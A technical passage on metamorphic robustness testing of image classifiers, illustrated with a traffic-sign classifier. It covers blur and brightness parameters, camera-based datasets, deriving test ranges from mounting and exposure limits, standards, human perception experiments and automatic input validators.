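A "blur of 3" is ambiguous for the same reason as a "brightness of 1.4". An averaging kernel 3 pixels wide spreads light about as much as a Gaussian with a σ of 0.8, while a defocus disc with a radius of 3 pixels corresponds to a σ of about 1.5. Near the edge of the image, the kernel extends past the last pixel, so the program has to fill in the missing values. If it fills them with zeros, the image gets a dark border, and the control for black corners applies here too.

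Digital blur also differs from real blur in very bright areas. Suppose a reflection on a sign is ten times as bright as the camera can record, so the camera stores it as 255. An out-of-focus lens could have spread the original light over ten pixels before the sensor clipped it, and each could have reached 255. Blurring the stored image spreads only the 255, so each of the ten pixels receives about 26.

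### Resolution

A 3-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 0.8 pixels in a 32-pixel image and by about 5.9 pixels in a 224-pixel one, which is 2.6% of the image width in both cases. The side effects still differ between the two resolutions, because the movement in the small image is less than one pixel and the result therefore depends heavily on the interpolation.

The relative width of a blur depends on image size. A blur of 2 pixels covers 6.3% of the width of a 32-pixel image but 0.9% of a 224-pixel one. The YAMLE code adjusts for this. At the third of its five severity levels, σ is 0.7 pixels for images up to 32 pixels wide, 1 pixel for 64-pixel images and 3 pixels for anything larger. The adjustment is not proportional, since 0.7 pixels is 2.2% of 32 while 3 pixels is 1.3% of 224. The code also halves the level-3 brightness offset for the smallest images, from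 0.3 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, although brightness does not depend on the number of pixels. The same severity level therefore doesn't necessarily produce an equal physical change at every image size.

At low resolution, a kernel can lose its shape. For images up to 32 pixels wide, the first three levels of defocus blur in YAMLE use a disc with a radius of at most half a pixel. A disc that small contains only one pixel, so all the blurring comes from a slight Gaussian smoothing that the code adds to soften the disc's edge.

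### The order of operations

Most classifiers need an input of fixed size, so a program resizes each picture first. If the tester applies a Gaussian blur with a σ of 2 pixels to the German benchmark and then resizes the pictures to 32 pixels, σ becomes 0.3 pixels on the widest sign (222 pixels) and 4.3 on the smallest (15 pixels). Resizing first keeps σ at 2 pixels on every image that reaches the classifier, though blurring first is closer to a fault in the camera.

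Many programs normalise pixel values after resizing. They rescale the values to suit the network, for instance by subtracting 127.5 and dividing by 63.75, so that they run from −2 to 2. An offset of 40 makes no sense on that scale. A gain of 1.4 pushes values away from the middle instead of brightening the whole picture. It darkens a pixel at 100 to the equivalent of 89, whereas the same gain on the original scale would give 140. Gamma correction fails for negative values, and PyTorch warns of a similar problem with its function that shifts hues. Some programs subtract each picture's own average, which cancels any offset except where clipping has occurred, so a classifier that receives these pictures passes most offset tests automatically.

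Brightening and blurring can also give different results depending on which comes first. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 250 and 150, the offset is 40 and the blur averages the two. Blurring first gives 200, which brightening raises to 240. Brightening first gives 290, which is clipped to 255, and 190, and these average to about 223. Without clipping, both orders would give 240. For offsets and gains, the tester can avoid the problem by keeping values unrounded and unclipped until the last step. For gamma correction, the order still matters because the change is not linear.

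*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019), a tool that searches for combinations of changes that make a network fail, applies the changes in a fixed order. It changes contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and noise in sequence, then makes at most one geometric change, such as a rotation or a shift. Ben Braiek and Khomh allow only one because several together would more often produce pictures that never occur in reality. Rotating last also keeps the corners black, whereas a brightness offset of 40 applied afterwards would turn them grey.

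### How closely digital changes imitate a camera

A digital test alters a finished photograph, while real changes in light act before the camera records the image. To study the real changes, Baek, Park and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES dataset, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and took 202,000 pictures of them with a camera. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the sensor's sensitivity to light (ISO), the shutter speed and the size of the lens opening. They also took some pictures with automatic exposure. Nothing in the scene moved, so the dataset provides no evidence about rotation or motion blur.

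A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore followed with ImageNet-ES Diverse, 192,000 pictures of 1,000 images under six lighting conditions. These images were prints, as *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains in comparing the two datasets. Traffic signs also reflect light rather than produce it, so the prints are the closer match for the sign classifier. Baek and colleagues tested twelve models on both datasets, with these accuracies in per cent:

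| Model | Original images | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual average | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of twelve | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

The manual averages cover an enormous range of exposures, so they are less alarming than they look. Both test sets use shutter times from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, ISO values from 250 to 16,000 and lens openings from f/5 to f/16. Together, these ranges make the exposure at the brightest setting about 160,000 times that at the darkest. Many of the pictures must be almost black or almost white, and no tester would expect a classifier to label them correctly. With the lamps on, ResNet50's accuracy on the screen pictures ranged from 4.5% at the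 worst settings to 79.0% at the best.

The results for automatic exposure are harder to dismiss, since a camera in a car would normally use it. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like and does not suit the models. It did worse on average than the manual settings in photographs of a screen but better in photographs of prints, so part of the first result may be due to the unusual task of photographing a bright screen in a dark room. Automatic exposure also compensates for much of any uniform increase in sunlight, so a brightness test that applies an offset or a gain imitates a wrongly exposed picture more than a sunnier day.

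Each camera setting that changes brightness also affects the image in other ways. A higher ISO adds noise, a slow shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wide lens opening blurs whatever lies outside the plane of focus. A digital test varies one of these effects at a time, which makes a violation easier to interpret but misses failures that occur only when several effects are combined.

If digital changes were a good substitute for camera changes, training a network on them should also improve its performance on real pictures. The 2024 work tested this by further training ResNet50 on images altered in different ways. ImageNet-C contains noise and weather effects as well as blur and brightness.

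| Changes in the additional training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Plus simple changes of colour and tone | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Plus two stronger digital methods | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with camera pictures | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of the digital changes, with camera pictures | 57.9 | 53.7 |

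The stronger digital methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the digital benchmark but lowered it by 1.3 points on the camera pictures, so the gain did not carry over. Hendrycks (2021) similarly found that varied digital changes in training helped on ImageNet-C but did not markedly improve accuracy on three other photograph collections with naturally occurring variation. Training on camera pictures added 4 to 6 points on ImageNet-ES. Some of that improvement may be specific to the studio, because the training and test pictures came from the same screen in the same room.

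In the same work, a ResNet50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% on the manually exposed pictures, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet50. It was also trained on more images, so the digital changes to its training images may not explain the higher score.

A tester with access to the car's camera can compare a computed brightness change with a real change in exposure. The tester photographs a printed 50 km/h sign at two known exposures, finds the gain or gamma that brings the first picture closest to the second, and runs the classifier on both the adjusted first picture and the second. If the predictions often differ over many signs, the formula is a poor approximation of exposure changes in that camera.

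## Setting ranges from the conditions of use

Once the formula matches the camera, the tester must decide how far to rotate, darken or blur each picture. A setting is plausible only if the change occurs where people will use the classifier and the image keeps its class. Neither condition implies the other. A 50 km/h sign rotated by 90 degrees still shows the same speed limit, but a camera fixed behind a windscreen will almost never photograph one at that angle. Thick fog is common on some roads in November, but it can hide a sign so well that nobody could name its class.

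The tester can study the car, the camera and the roads to find out whether a change in brightness, rotation or blur occurs in use. The tester also needs evidence of whether people can still recognise what the changed image shows, because that determines whether it keeps its class.

### Published ranges

Few published ranges rest on conditions of use. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic* *Test Cases*, describe a typical procedure. They began with a wide range of settings, drew random values from it and looked at the resulting pictures of clothes. If the pictures lost their meaning or strayed too far from the originals, they narrowed the range and tried again. Other testers used similar methods or took over an existing range:

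| Work | Change | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spieker and Gotlieb | Rotation | −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 5, without 0 | No reason given |
| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Brightness, blur, rotation and others | Bounds tuned by hand | The image should keep its meaning |
| Merlo and colleagues | Rotation, shifting and scaling | Wide range narrowed by trial and error | The image should keep its meaning |
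| Arif and colleagues | Brightness offset | 20 to 100 in steps of 20 | Taken from *DeepTest* |

Someone tuning a range by eye can tell that a rotated shirt is still a shirt, but not whether any camera will ever photograph it at that angle. The automatic similarity score that Ben Braiek and Khomh used to reject badly damaged pictures has the same limitation.

The offsets in the last row come from tests of an object detector on 1,000 city driving scenes. They only brighten the picture, so they don't cover dusk or shade. The largest offset, 100, sets every pixel value of 155 or more to 255. Arif and colleagues leave the choice of realistic settings to experts who know where the system will operate. That is reasonable for a general tool, but a user who keeps the borrowed values has skipped that step.

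The very wide range of rotations is easier to justify. Spieker and Gotlieb wanted to find the smallest rotation that makes a classifier fail, so it makes sense to start with a wide range. They suggest using such boundaries as a starting point for requirements. But a failure at 85 degrees is no reason to reject a classifier for use in a car, whereas it could be a serious fault in an app for photos that people take with their phones held sideways.

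### Rotation from mounting tolerances

To derive a range, the tester can list the causes of a change, find a limit for each and combine the limits. For rotation, what matters is how far the sign tilts relative to the camera. Suppose the mounting allows the camera to sit 1 degree off level, the car body leans by up to 2 degrees in a bend, the road slopes sideways by up to 2 degrees and a signpost may lean by 3. (These limits are invented. Real ones would come from the camera's drawings and from measurements of cars and roads.)

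If every cause reaches its limit in the same direction, the total is 8 degrees. This will be rare if the causes are independent, so engineers often add the squares of the limits and take the root:

$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2+2^2+3^2} \approx 4.2.$$

The tester could use 8 degrees as the range and report results beyond 4.2 degrees separately. Of the 36 angles in the table's first row, only −5 and 5 lie within 8 degrees. Steps of 1 degree would give 16 angles in that range.

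This range covers only tilt within the picture. A camera that points slightly too far left or right mainly shifts the sign across the frame. A sign that has twisted around its post looks narrower from the road, and rotating the image cannot imitate that.

### Brightness from exposure limits

Automatic exposure compensates for most changes in daylight, so the range depends on where the compensation fails. The exposure E, meaning the amount of light that the camera records after amplification, follows

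$$E \propto \frac{L\,t\,S}{N^2},$$

where L is the light falling on the scene, t the exposure time, S the sensor's sensitivity and N the f-number of the lens. As the light fades, the camera raises t and S. Once both have reached their maximum, the picture gets darker. If E₀ is the correct exposure and the camera stores brightness with the typical exponent of 2.2, the pixel values change by a gain of

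$$g = \left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{1/2.2}.$$

Suppose the camera reaches its maximum settings at 40 lux, a unit for the light falling on a surface, and the darkest roads on its routes have 10 lux. On those roads the camera records a quarter of the light it needs, and the gain is 0.53, so a pixel that should be 100 is stored as 53.

Images can be too bright when the camera adjusts too slowly to a change in light, for example as a car leaves a tunnel. If the camera's logs record up to four times the correct exposure in the first few frames, the gain reaches 1.88, which clips every pixel value above 135. The tester would then use gains from 0.53 to 1.88. This range doesn't establish whether a person could read a sign at either end.

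Without such figures, the tester can record pixel values and exposure settings during ordinary driving and take the range from those. The recordings have to include nights and winter months. The German benchmark would be unsuitable because it has only daytime pictures.

### Blur from movement and focus

Motion blur is as long as the distance that the picture shifts while the shutter is open. A camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels has an average of 32 pixels per degree. If the car turns at 20 degrees a second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the smear is

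$$20 \times 0.01 \times 32 = 6.4 \text{ pixels}.$$

An ordinary lens without fisheye distortion gives about 29 pixels per degree in the middle of this view and 39 at the sides, so the smear ranges from 5.8 pixels in the middle to 7.7 at the sides.

Signs also smear when the car drives straight ahead, because they move towards the side of the picture as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, a sign 3 metres to the side moves across the view at about 22 degrees a second when it is 10 metres ahead, but only 2.6 when it is 30 metres ahead.

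These lengths apply to the full camera frame, so the tester has to rescale them to the classifier's input. For a sign 60 centimetres wide and an input of 32 by 32 pixels, the average of 32 pixels per degree gives:

| | Sign 10 m ahead | Sign 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the sign in the frame | 105 pixels | 36 pixels |
| Smear from turning, in the frame | 6.4 pixels | 6.4 pixels |
| Smear from turning, after resizing | 1.9 pixels | 5.6 pixels |
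| Smear from driving past, in the frame | 7.0 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| Smear from driving past, after resizing | 2.1 pixels | 0.7 pixels |

Turning blurs the distant sign more, because resizing shrinks its smear only slightly. In a left-hand bend, the smears from the two movements add up for a sign on the right, reaching about 4 pixels for the near sign and 6 for the distant one. A single range for all resized pictures would therefore blur near signs more than driving does. The tester can avoid this by blurring the whole frame before cutting out the sign, or by setting the range according to the sign's original size.

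If heat moves the sensor away from the plane of focus, a distant point of light becomes a disc whose width is the displacement divided by the f-number. A displacement of 20 micrometres behind an f/2 lens gives a disc 10 micrometres wide, which is 2.8 pixels if each pixel is 3.6 micrometres wide. The tester would therefore use defocus blur with a radius of up to 1.4 pixels in the full frame. After resizing, the radius is 0.4 pixels on the near sign and 1.2 on the distant one.

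### Hazard checklists

These calculations cover only the causes the tester has thought of. To make the search more systematic, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted a procedure from safety engineering called hazard and operability analysis in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). Analysts go through a system part by part and consider what would happen if some property were missing, too high, too low or otherwise different from what the designers intended. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer-vision experts spent a year on the analysis and found over 900 possible hazards. They published the list for others to extend, and Hu and colleagues later counted 1,470 entries.

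Each entry combines a place in the process of seeing, a property of that place and a guide word for how the property changes. The places are the light source, the medium between object and camera, the object, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. A dark picture of a speed-limit sign could come from too little light at dusk, too much smoke in the air or too short an exposure. Each cause has its own limit on how dark the picture can get, so a tester who considers only dusk may set the brightness range too narrow.

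Hu and colleagues used the checklist to choose transformations for their requirements. They removed entries about the algorithm, the number of observers and changes over time, because altering a single image cannot represent them, which left 954 entries. They compared these with 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a software library for altering images. Defocus blur, for example, matches entry 1018, on the observer's focus. They judged 45 of the 50 transformations safety-related, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of images. They kept one transformation per entry, which left eight, including brightness and defocus blur but not rotation.

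The hazard checklist doesn't narrow the choice of transformations much, since 45 of 50 pass it. With 954 hazards on the list, almost any change to a picture resembles one of them. The checklist is more useful for finding hazards that the existing tests miss. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* proposes this use for image collections, where new test cases can fill the gaps.

Matching blur to a camera going out of focus doesn't establish how much blur to test. Hu and colleagues took their limits from people's answers, so a change within those limits may still be larger than any the car will encounter.

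### How often each value occurs

A range treats a common tilt of 1 degree and a rare tilt of 8 degrees alike. The definition by Hu and colleagues therefore also includes a distribution P_C, which gives the probability of each parameter value. If v(c) is the share of pairs that violate the relation at value c, the overall violation rate is

$$V = \sum_{c \in C} P_C(c)\,v(c).$$

The choice of P_C can change the result a great deal, as these invented figures for the sign classifier show:

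| Tilt in either direction | Violation rate | Share of tests with evenly spread angles | Share of signs on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 degrees | 1% | 25% | 80% |
| 2 to 4 degrees | 3% | 25% | 15% |
| 4 to 8 degrees | 12% | 50% | 5% |
| Overall | | 7% | 1.9% |

The 1.9% figure is the better estimate for the road. But if the tester draws angles in those proportions, only about 50 of 1,000 tests go beyond 4 degrees, where the classifier is weakest. It is better to spread the tests evenly and weight the results afterwards, which gives a realistic average without neglecting the rare angles.

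Even a realistic average can obscure recurring errors in one car. A car's body lean changes from second to second, but a camera mounted 1 degree off level stays tilted. Its errors will recur on every trip, while a car with a level camera may have hardly any.

The proportions also depend on who uses the system. A van that makes deliveries at night may encounter the same range of brightness as a commuter's car, but far more of its pictures will be dark. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives a similar example about speech recognition. If developers design a system for equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, its performance may change even though no new kind of speaker has appeared.

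### Changes that occur together

Separate ranges for brightness and blur do not show which combinations occur. In the example above, a lack of light darkens the picture only after the exposure time has reached its maximum. If that maximum is 10 milliseconds, any picture that is too dark for this reason also has the full 6.4-pixel smear when the car is turning at 20 degrees a second. If the car turns as it leaves a tunnel, a picture can be both smeared and too bright, because the camera is still using the long exposure.

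Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that works in fog alone or with motion blur alone but fails when both are present. A classifier that is right on 90% of images under one change and 80% under another should be right on 72% under both if the changes act independently. A lower figure would mean that the changes make each other worse. The tester has to measure this, and the number of tests grows quickly. Three changes at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 216 combinations.

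A full grid of this kind also contains combinations that the camera cannot produce, such as a long smear in steady sunlight, because the exposure is short. The tester can leave these out by varying the light level, speed and rate of turn instead of setting brightness and smear separately. The tester then calculates the exposure time from these values, and the resulting brightness and smear.

### What standards require

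The second part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers mathematical proofs of robustness. It defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment, and recommends bounds for those attributes. For example, a system for photographing faces might need faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of the face visible. Anyone who reports that a network's output is stable must state the domain in which this holds, and a comparison of two networks is accurate only if both use the same domain. By this rule, a violation rate for rotations up to 90 degrees cannot be accurately compared with one for rotations up to 8 degrees.

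The third part, on statistical tests, is a draft dated 8 December 2025 that ISO/IEC circulated for comment, so its wording may change. It mentions metamorphic testing among its methods. Developers must document the intended domain of use. The draft also recommends ("should") that they describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the changes that the system will face, but it requires ("shall") them to justify the pass mark, such as the largest acceptable violation rate. A developer could therefore comply with a poorly justified range, although widening or narrowing the range can decide whether the classifier passes.

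The draft is stricter about combinations, requiring developers to test each change separately where possible and to test meaningful combinations as well. It describes two ways to find the changes. Developers can split the intended environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, or they can start from data on failures in the field. The calculations for the car's camera use the first approach, and they would miss a cause such as a bracket that loosens with age, which failure data could reveal.

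After release, developers must regularly collect data from actual use and check it against the same pass marks. For the sign classifier, these checks matter whenever a garage replaces a windscreen. If the new mounting leaves the camera 3 degrees off level instead of 1, the largest tilt rises from 8 to 10 degrees, and the earlier tests no longer cover the full range.

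## Setting ranges by whether the image keeps its class

The exposure calculation for the car's camera gave brightness gains from 0.53 to 1.88, but it could not show whether a person can still read the sign at either end. If nobody can, a tester has no grounds for requiring the prediction "50 km/h". The most direct way to find out is to show people the changed pictures and count their mistakes. Hu and colleagues did this for the two requirements in their 2022 paper, reasoning that a change that does not affect people's answers should not affect the classifier's either. The human-tolerated range is the range of visual change over which people's answers do not get measurably worse.

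### A score for visible change

Hu and colleagues don't state this range in gains or blur radii, because the same setting can affect two photographs very differently, as with the overexposed sign earlier. Simple distances between images are no better. If no pixels clip, adding 40 to every pixel gives a mean squared error of 1,600. So does adding 40 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 40 from the rest, although the first image is only lighter and the second is covered in speckle.

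They built a score called visual change, Δ_v, from two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether a person would notice the difference at all, and is infinite if not. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 if the quality is unchanged, lower if the picture has got worse and higher if it has improved. For an original x and a changed image x′, the score is

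$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if VSNR} = \infty \text{ or VIF} > 1,\\ 1-\text{VIF} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a car scores 0.507 after a brightness change and 0.985 after defocus blur. ResNet50 recognised the car after the brightness change but not after the blur. Hu and colleagues write that people have no trouble recognising it in either picture.

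To apply a limit on Δ_v, the tester computes the score of each follow-up image and discards any image whose score is above the limit. The permitted gain therefore varies between photographs. A gain of 1.88 might be acceptable for a sign in deep shade but far too much for one in direct sun. Under the rule for improved pictures, a large gain that makes a dim sign clearer scores 0, the same as a change that nobody can see.

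### Two thousand people looking for cars

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing of the image in the brain. The participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The time limit was meant to make the comparison between people and classifiers fair.

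The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of original and changed images and collected five answers for every image, for a total of 40,000 answers on changed images and 40,000 on originals. No participant saw more than one version of a photograph, so nobody could recognise a blurred car from having just seen the sharp one. People make mistakes even on original images when they have only 200 milliseconds, so Hu and colleagues compared accuracy on the changed images with accuracy on the originals rather than with a perfect score.

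To find where the range ends, they grouped the pairs by Δ_v into equal-width intervals between 0 and 1. They computed people's accuracy in each interval, smoothed the curve and compared each interval with the originals using a one-sided binomial test. Under the formal rule, the range ends at the first interval where the probability that people do worse than on the originals reaches 5%. They set a separate limit for prediction preservation in the same way, using the share of answers that stayed the same. The baseline for this limit is the 5% of pairs with the smallest visible changes.

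The paper also describes the limit as the point where people's performance drops "statistically significantly". This rule would be more lenient because it requires strong evidence of a drop, whereas the formal version sets the limit as soon as a drop is reasonably possible. Under the lenient rule, the range also depends on how many answers the tester collects. Suppose people classify 95% of the original images correctly. With 250 answers in an interval, accuracy has to fall to about 92% before the test detects a drop. With 50 answers, it has to fall to 88%, so a smaller experiment produces a wider range. A tester who reports a human-tolerated range should therefore report the number of answers behind it.

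Hu and colleagues argue that such experiments take little time. Five thousand answers at 0.2 seconds each take 1,000 seconds per transformation, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images three times. The 1,000 seconds include only the time spent looking, not answering, so the real difference is smaller.

### The limits they found

The paper gives these limits on Δ_v for five of the transformations. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a second experiment on small images, which covered four transformations but not blur.

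| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An example in the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet instead of 0.87 for both. Anyone reusing the numbers should check Hu and colleagues' published experimental data.

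The limit for defocus blur is very high. People could still tell cars from other things when only about 2% of the visual information was left, as measured by VIF. The blurred car that scored 0.985 is just outside this limit. The two limits for contrast are far apart because people start to change their answers at 0.28, but their accuracy holds until 0.77. With only two possible answers, accuracy can hold while answers change only if about as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

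### Thirteen classifiers on the same task

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 trained classifiers on the car task, six for ImageNet and seven for CIFAR-10. They drew batches of images with replacement, changed each image within the limit and compared the results before and after. The gap is the required score minus the score on changed images, so a negative gap means that the classifier did better than required. These are the lowest and highest gaps in percentage points:

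| Transformation and models | Gap in accuracy | Gap in predictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, six ImageNet models | 0.12 to 0.39 | −0.50 to 0.63 |
| Brightness, seven CIFAR-10 models | 1.79 to 3.73 | 3.87 to 6.45 |
| Defocus blur, six ImageNet models | 0.27 to 0.53 | −0.17 to 0.51 |

(One of the gaps for blur is printed as 0.053, or 5.3 points, but the accuracies beside it give 0.53.)

No model met the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds worse than it is, because the rule for passing is very strict. If σ is the standard deviation of the gap, a model passes only when

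$$\text{gap} + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0.$$

A classifier that is equally accurate on changed and original images would pass only about one time in twenty. ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the images with Gaussian noise, a gap of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that standard deviation, it would have to score 1.0 point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, but even a perfect score would be only 0.47 points higher. The standard deviation is large because each batch had only 50 images. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the pass or fail results, and for the ImageNet models most of the gaps are tiny.

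Ranking the models by these gaps also gives a different order from the benchmarks ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which rank them by accuracy at a few fixed strengths of each change. One CIFAR-10 network, RLATAugMixNoJSD, came second of seven for JPEG compression both on the benchmark and by its gap in accuracy, but last for prediction preservation, with only 93.7% of its predictions kept.

Other changes in rank are too small to matter. Under Gaussian noise, the six ImageNet models' gaps in the share of predictions kept range from −0.02 to 0.11 points, while the standard deviation for ResNet50 alone is 0.45 points. The results disagree with the benchmarks partly because of the ranges the benchmarks cover. ImageNet-C's brightness images go beyond the limit of what people tolerate, while its defocus blur images do not reach that limit.

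### From cars to speed limits

A tester cannot simply reuse the car experiment's limits of 0.87 for brightness and 0.98 for blur on the sign classifier, because telling a car from everything else is much easier than telling a 50 from an 80. Through heavy blur, a driver may see a round sign with a red rim but be unable to read the number. The car experiment's blur limit would include many such images, and the tester would count violations on signs that nobody can read.

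Giving participants only two answers also makes it harder to notice when they can no longer see the object. Suppose one picture in ten becomes unreadable and the participants guess. With two options they still get half of those right, so accuracy falls by about 5 points. With the benchmark's 43 sign classes they would get hardly any right, and accuracy would fall by almost 10 points.

The limits also depend on the images. For JPEG compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose unaltered images already look blurred to people. Hu and colleagues suggest that a tester could reuse results for road scenes on other scenes from the same area, taken with cameras of the same resolution and image quality. To check whether the limits depend on the particular images used, they recalculated the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found no difference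 from the full set. This is weak evidence because the full set contains both subsets.

They also drew every parameter value with equal probability, which affects what each interval of Δ_v contains. A brightness score of 0.7 can come from darkening or from overexposure. If people recognize objects better in one than in the other, a limit averaged over both will be too wide for one and too narrow for the other. For the car, separate limits for each direction would be better, since dark pictures at dusk may be far more common than overexposed ones.

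An experiment for the sign classifier could keep most of the design. Participants would need to know German traffic signs and would choose among all 43 classes, or at least among the eight speed limits. The tester would also have to decide how long to show each picture. Drivers usually see a sign for longer than 200 milliseconds, and with more time people could probably recognize signs under stronger changes. Showing the picture only briefly narrows the range, which makes the requirement on the classifier easier to meet.

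### Rotation

The study provides no range for rotation. VIF models image damage as a local weakening of the signal plus added noise, which describes blur and brightness changes well enough, but rotation moves the content. A sharp sign rotated by 8 degrees no longer lines up with the original, so its score would probably be low even though people can still read it.

In their earlier paper on human performance, Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision to support the view that rotation should have little effect on a picture's visual fidelity. They also write that a pedestrian detector should still work if the image is rotated "by a limited amount". They give no angles, so neither statement helps a tester choose between 8 and 30 degrees.

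Rotation doesn't really need a visual-change score, because an angle means the same thing in every photograph. A tester can show people signs at several angles and compare their accuracy on tilted and upright signs. The mounting tolerances for the car's camera gave a maximum tilt of 8 degrees, so the tester only needs to compare accuracy at 8 degrees and 0, not find the angle at which people start to fail.

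If people are right on 98.81% of upright signs, as in the German benchmark, about 800 answers at each of the two angles would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in accuracy to 97%. The tester should again rotate the full camera frame, because black corners may distract people as well as the classifier. The time limit matters more here, because someone who has several seconds can tilt their head.

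The tester should also break the results down by class, since an average over all 43 could hide a problem with "keep right".

### Automatic validity checks

Experiments with people take time, so a tool that generates thousands of test images needs a faster check. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared two automatic validators with the judgement of 220 people. They call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently assign it to one of the classes, even if it looks unrealistic. For example, a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog.

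Both validators use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. It is trained on the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validators treat a picture as invalid if its reconstruction is worse than a cut-off. SelfOracle sets the cut-off so that it would wrongly reject a chosen share of ordinary pictures, here 0.01%. Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) also uses a collection of unsuitable pictures and sets the cut-off where it best separates them from ordinary ones.

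Riccio and Tonella ran five generators, each of which produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers. Four of them also produced 20 images based on ImageNet. Two people classified each image or rejected it, and the study dropped images on which they disagreed. The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images on average. The last column below, calculated from the same data, is the agreement that a tester would get by accepting every image without looking:

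| Images | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

By this measure, neither validator did better than no check, and on ImageNet they rejected nothing. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoder had learned so many small features from this varied dataset that it could reconstruct almost any image, including some that people found meaningless.

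The results for the tool DeepXplore are the most relevant to brightness tests, because one of its operations adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel. This turned some images almost completely white or black. The two people agreed on 93 altered digits, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. Both validators accepted all 18 that the people rejected. Of the 75 that the people accepted, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. The original digits have a pure black background, and a slightly grey one was enough to make a readable digit unlike what the autoencoder had learned to rebuild. A nearly uniform picture is easy to rebuild, which may be why the validators accepted the unreadable images.

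An image can also be valid and belong to a different class from the original, which neither validator checks. All the house-number images started from a 5, and these are the shares that people found valid and, among those, the shares that still showed a 5:

| Generator | What it changes | Valid | Still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, patches and squares of pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Slight noise | 96% | 50% |
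| Sinvad | The compressed form of the image | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The features inside an image-generating network | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their class. A brightness or blur test would probably preserve the class more often, because it cannot redraw a digit as freely as Sinvad or DeepJanus can. These figures also cover only images that the tools counted as misclassified, which makes changed labels look more common than they are among all generated images. If a tool turns a 5 into a readable 6 and the classifier answers "6", the tool records a failure even though the answer is correct.

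The same effect can inflate the number of violations reported in a metamorphic test. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 follow-up images and ten of them have changed class. If the classifier fails on 2% of the other 990, that is about 20 genuine violations. If it also classifies nine of the ten changed images correctly, those are counted as nine false violations. Almost a third of the reported violations are then false, even though only 1% of the images were unsuitable.

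*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) left out automatic validators for the reasons Riccio and Tonella had found. Instead, 364 people judged images from three kinds of generative model, including diffusion models. Starting from 100 images of house numbers, no model at either strength produced more than 15 misclassified images that were both valid and of the original class.

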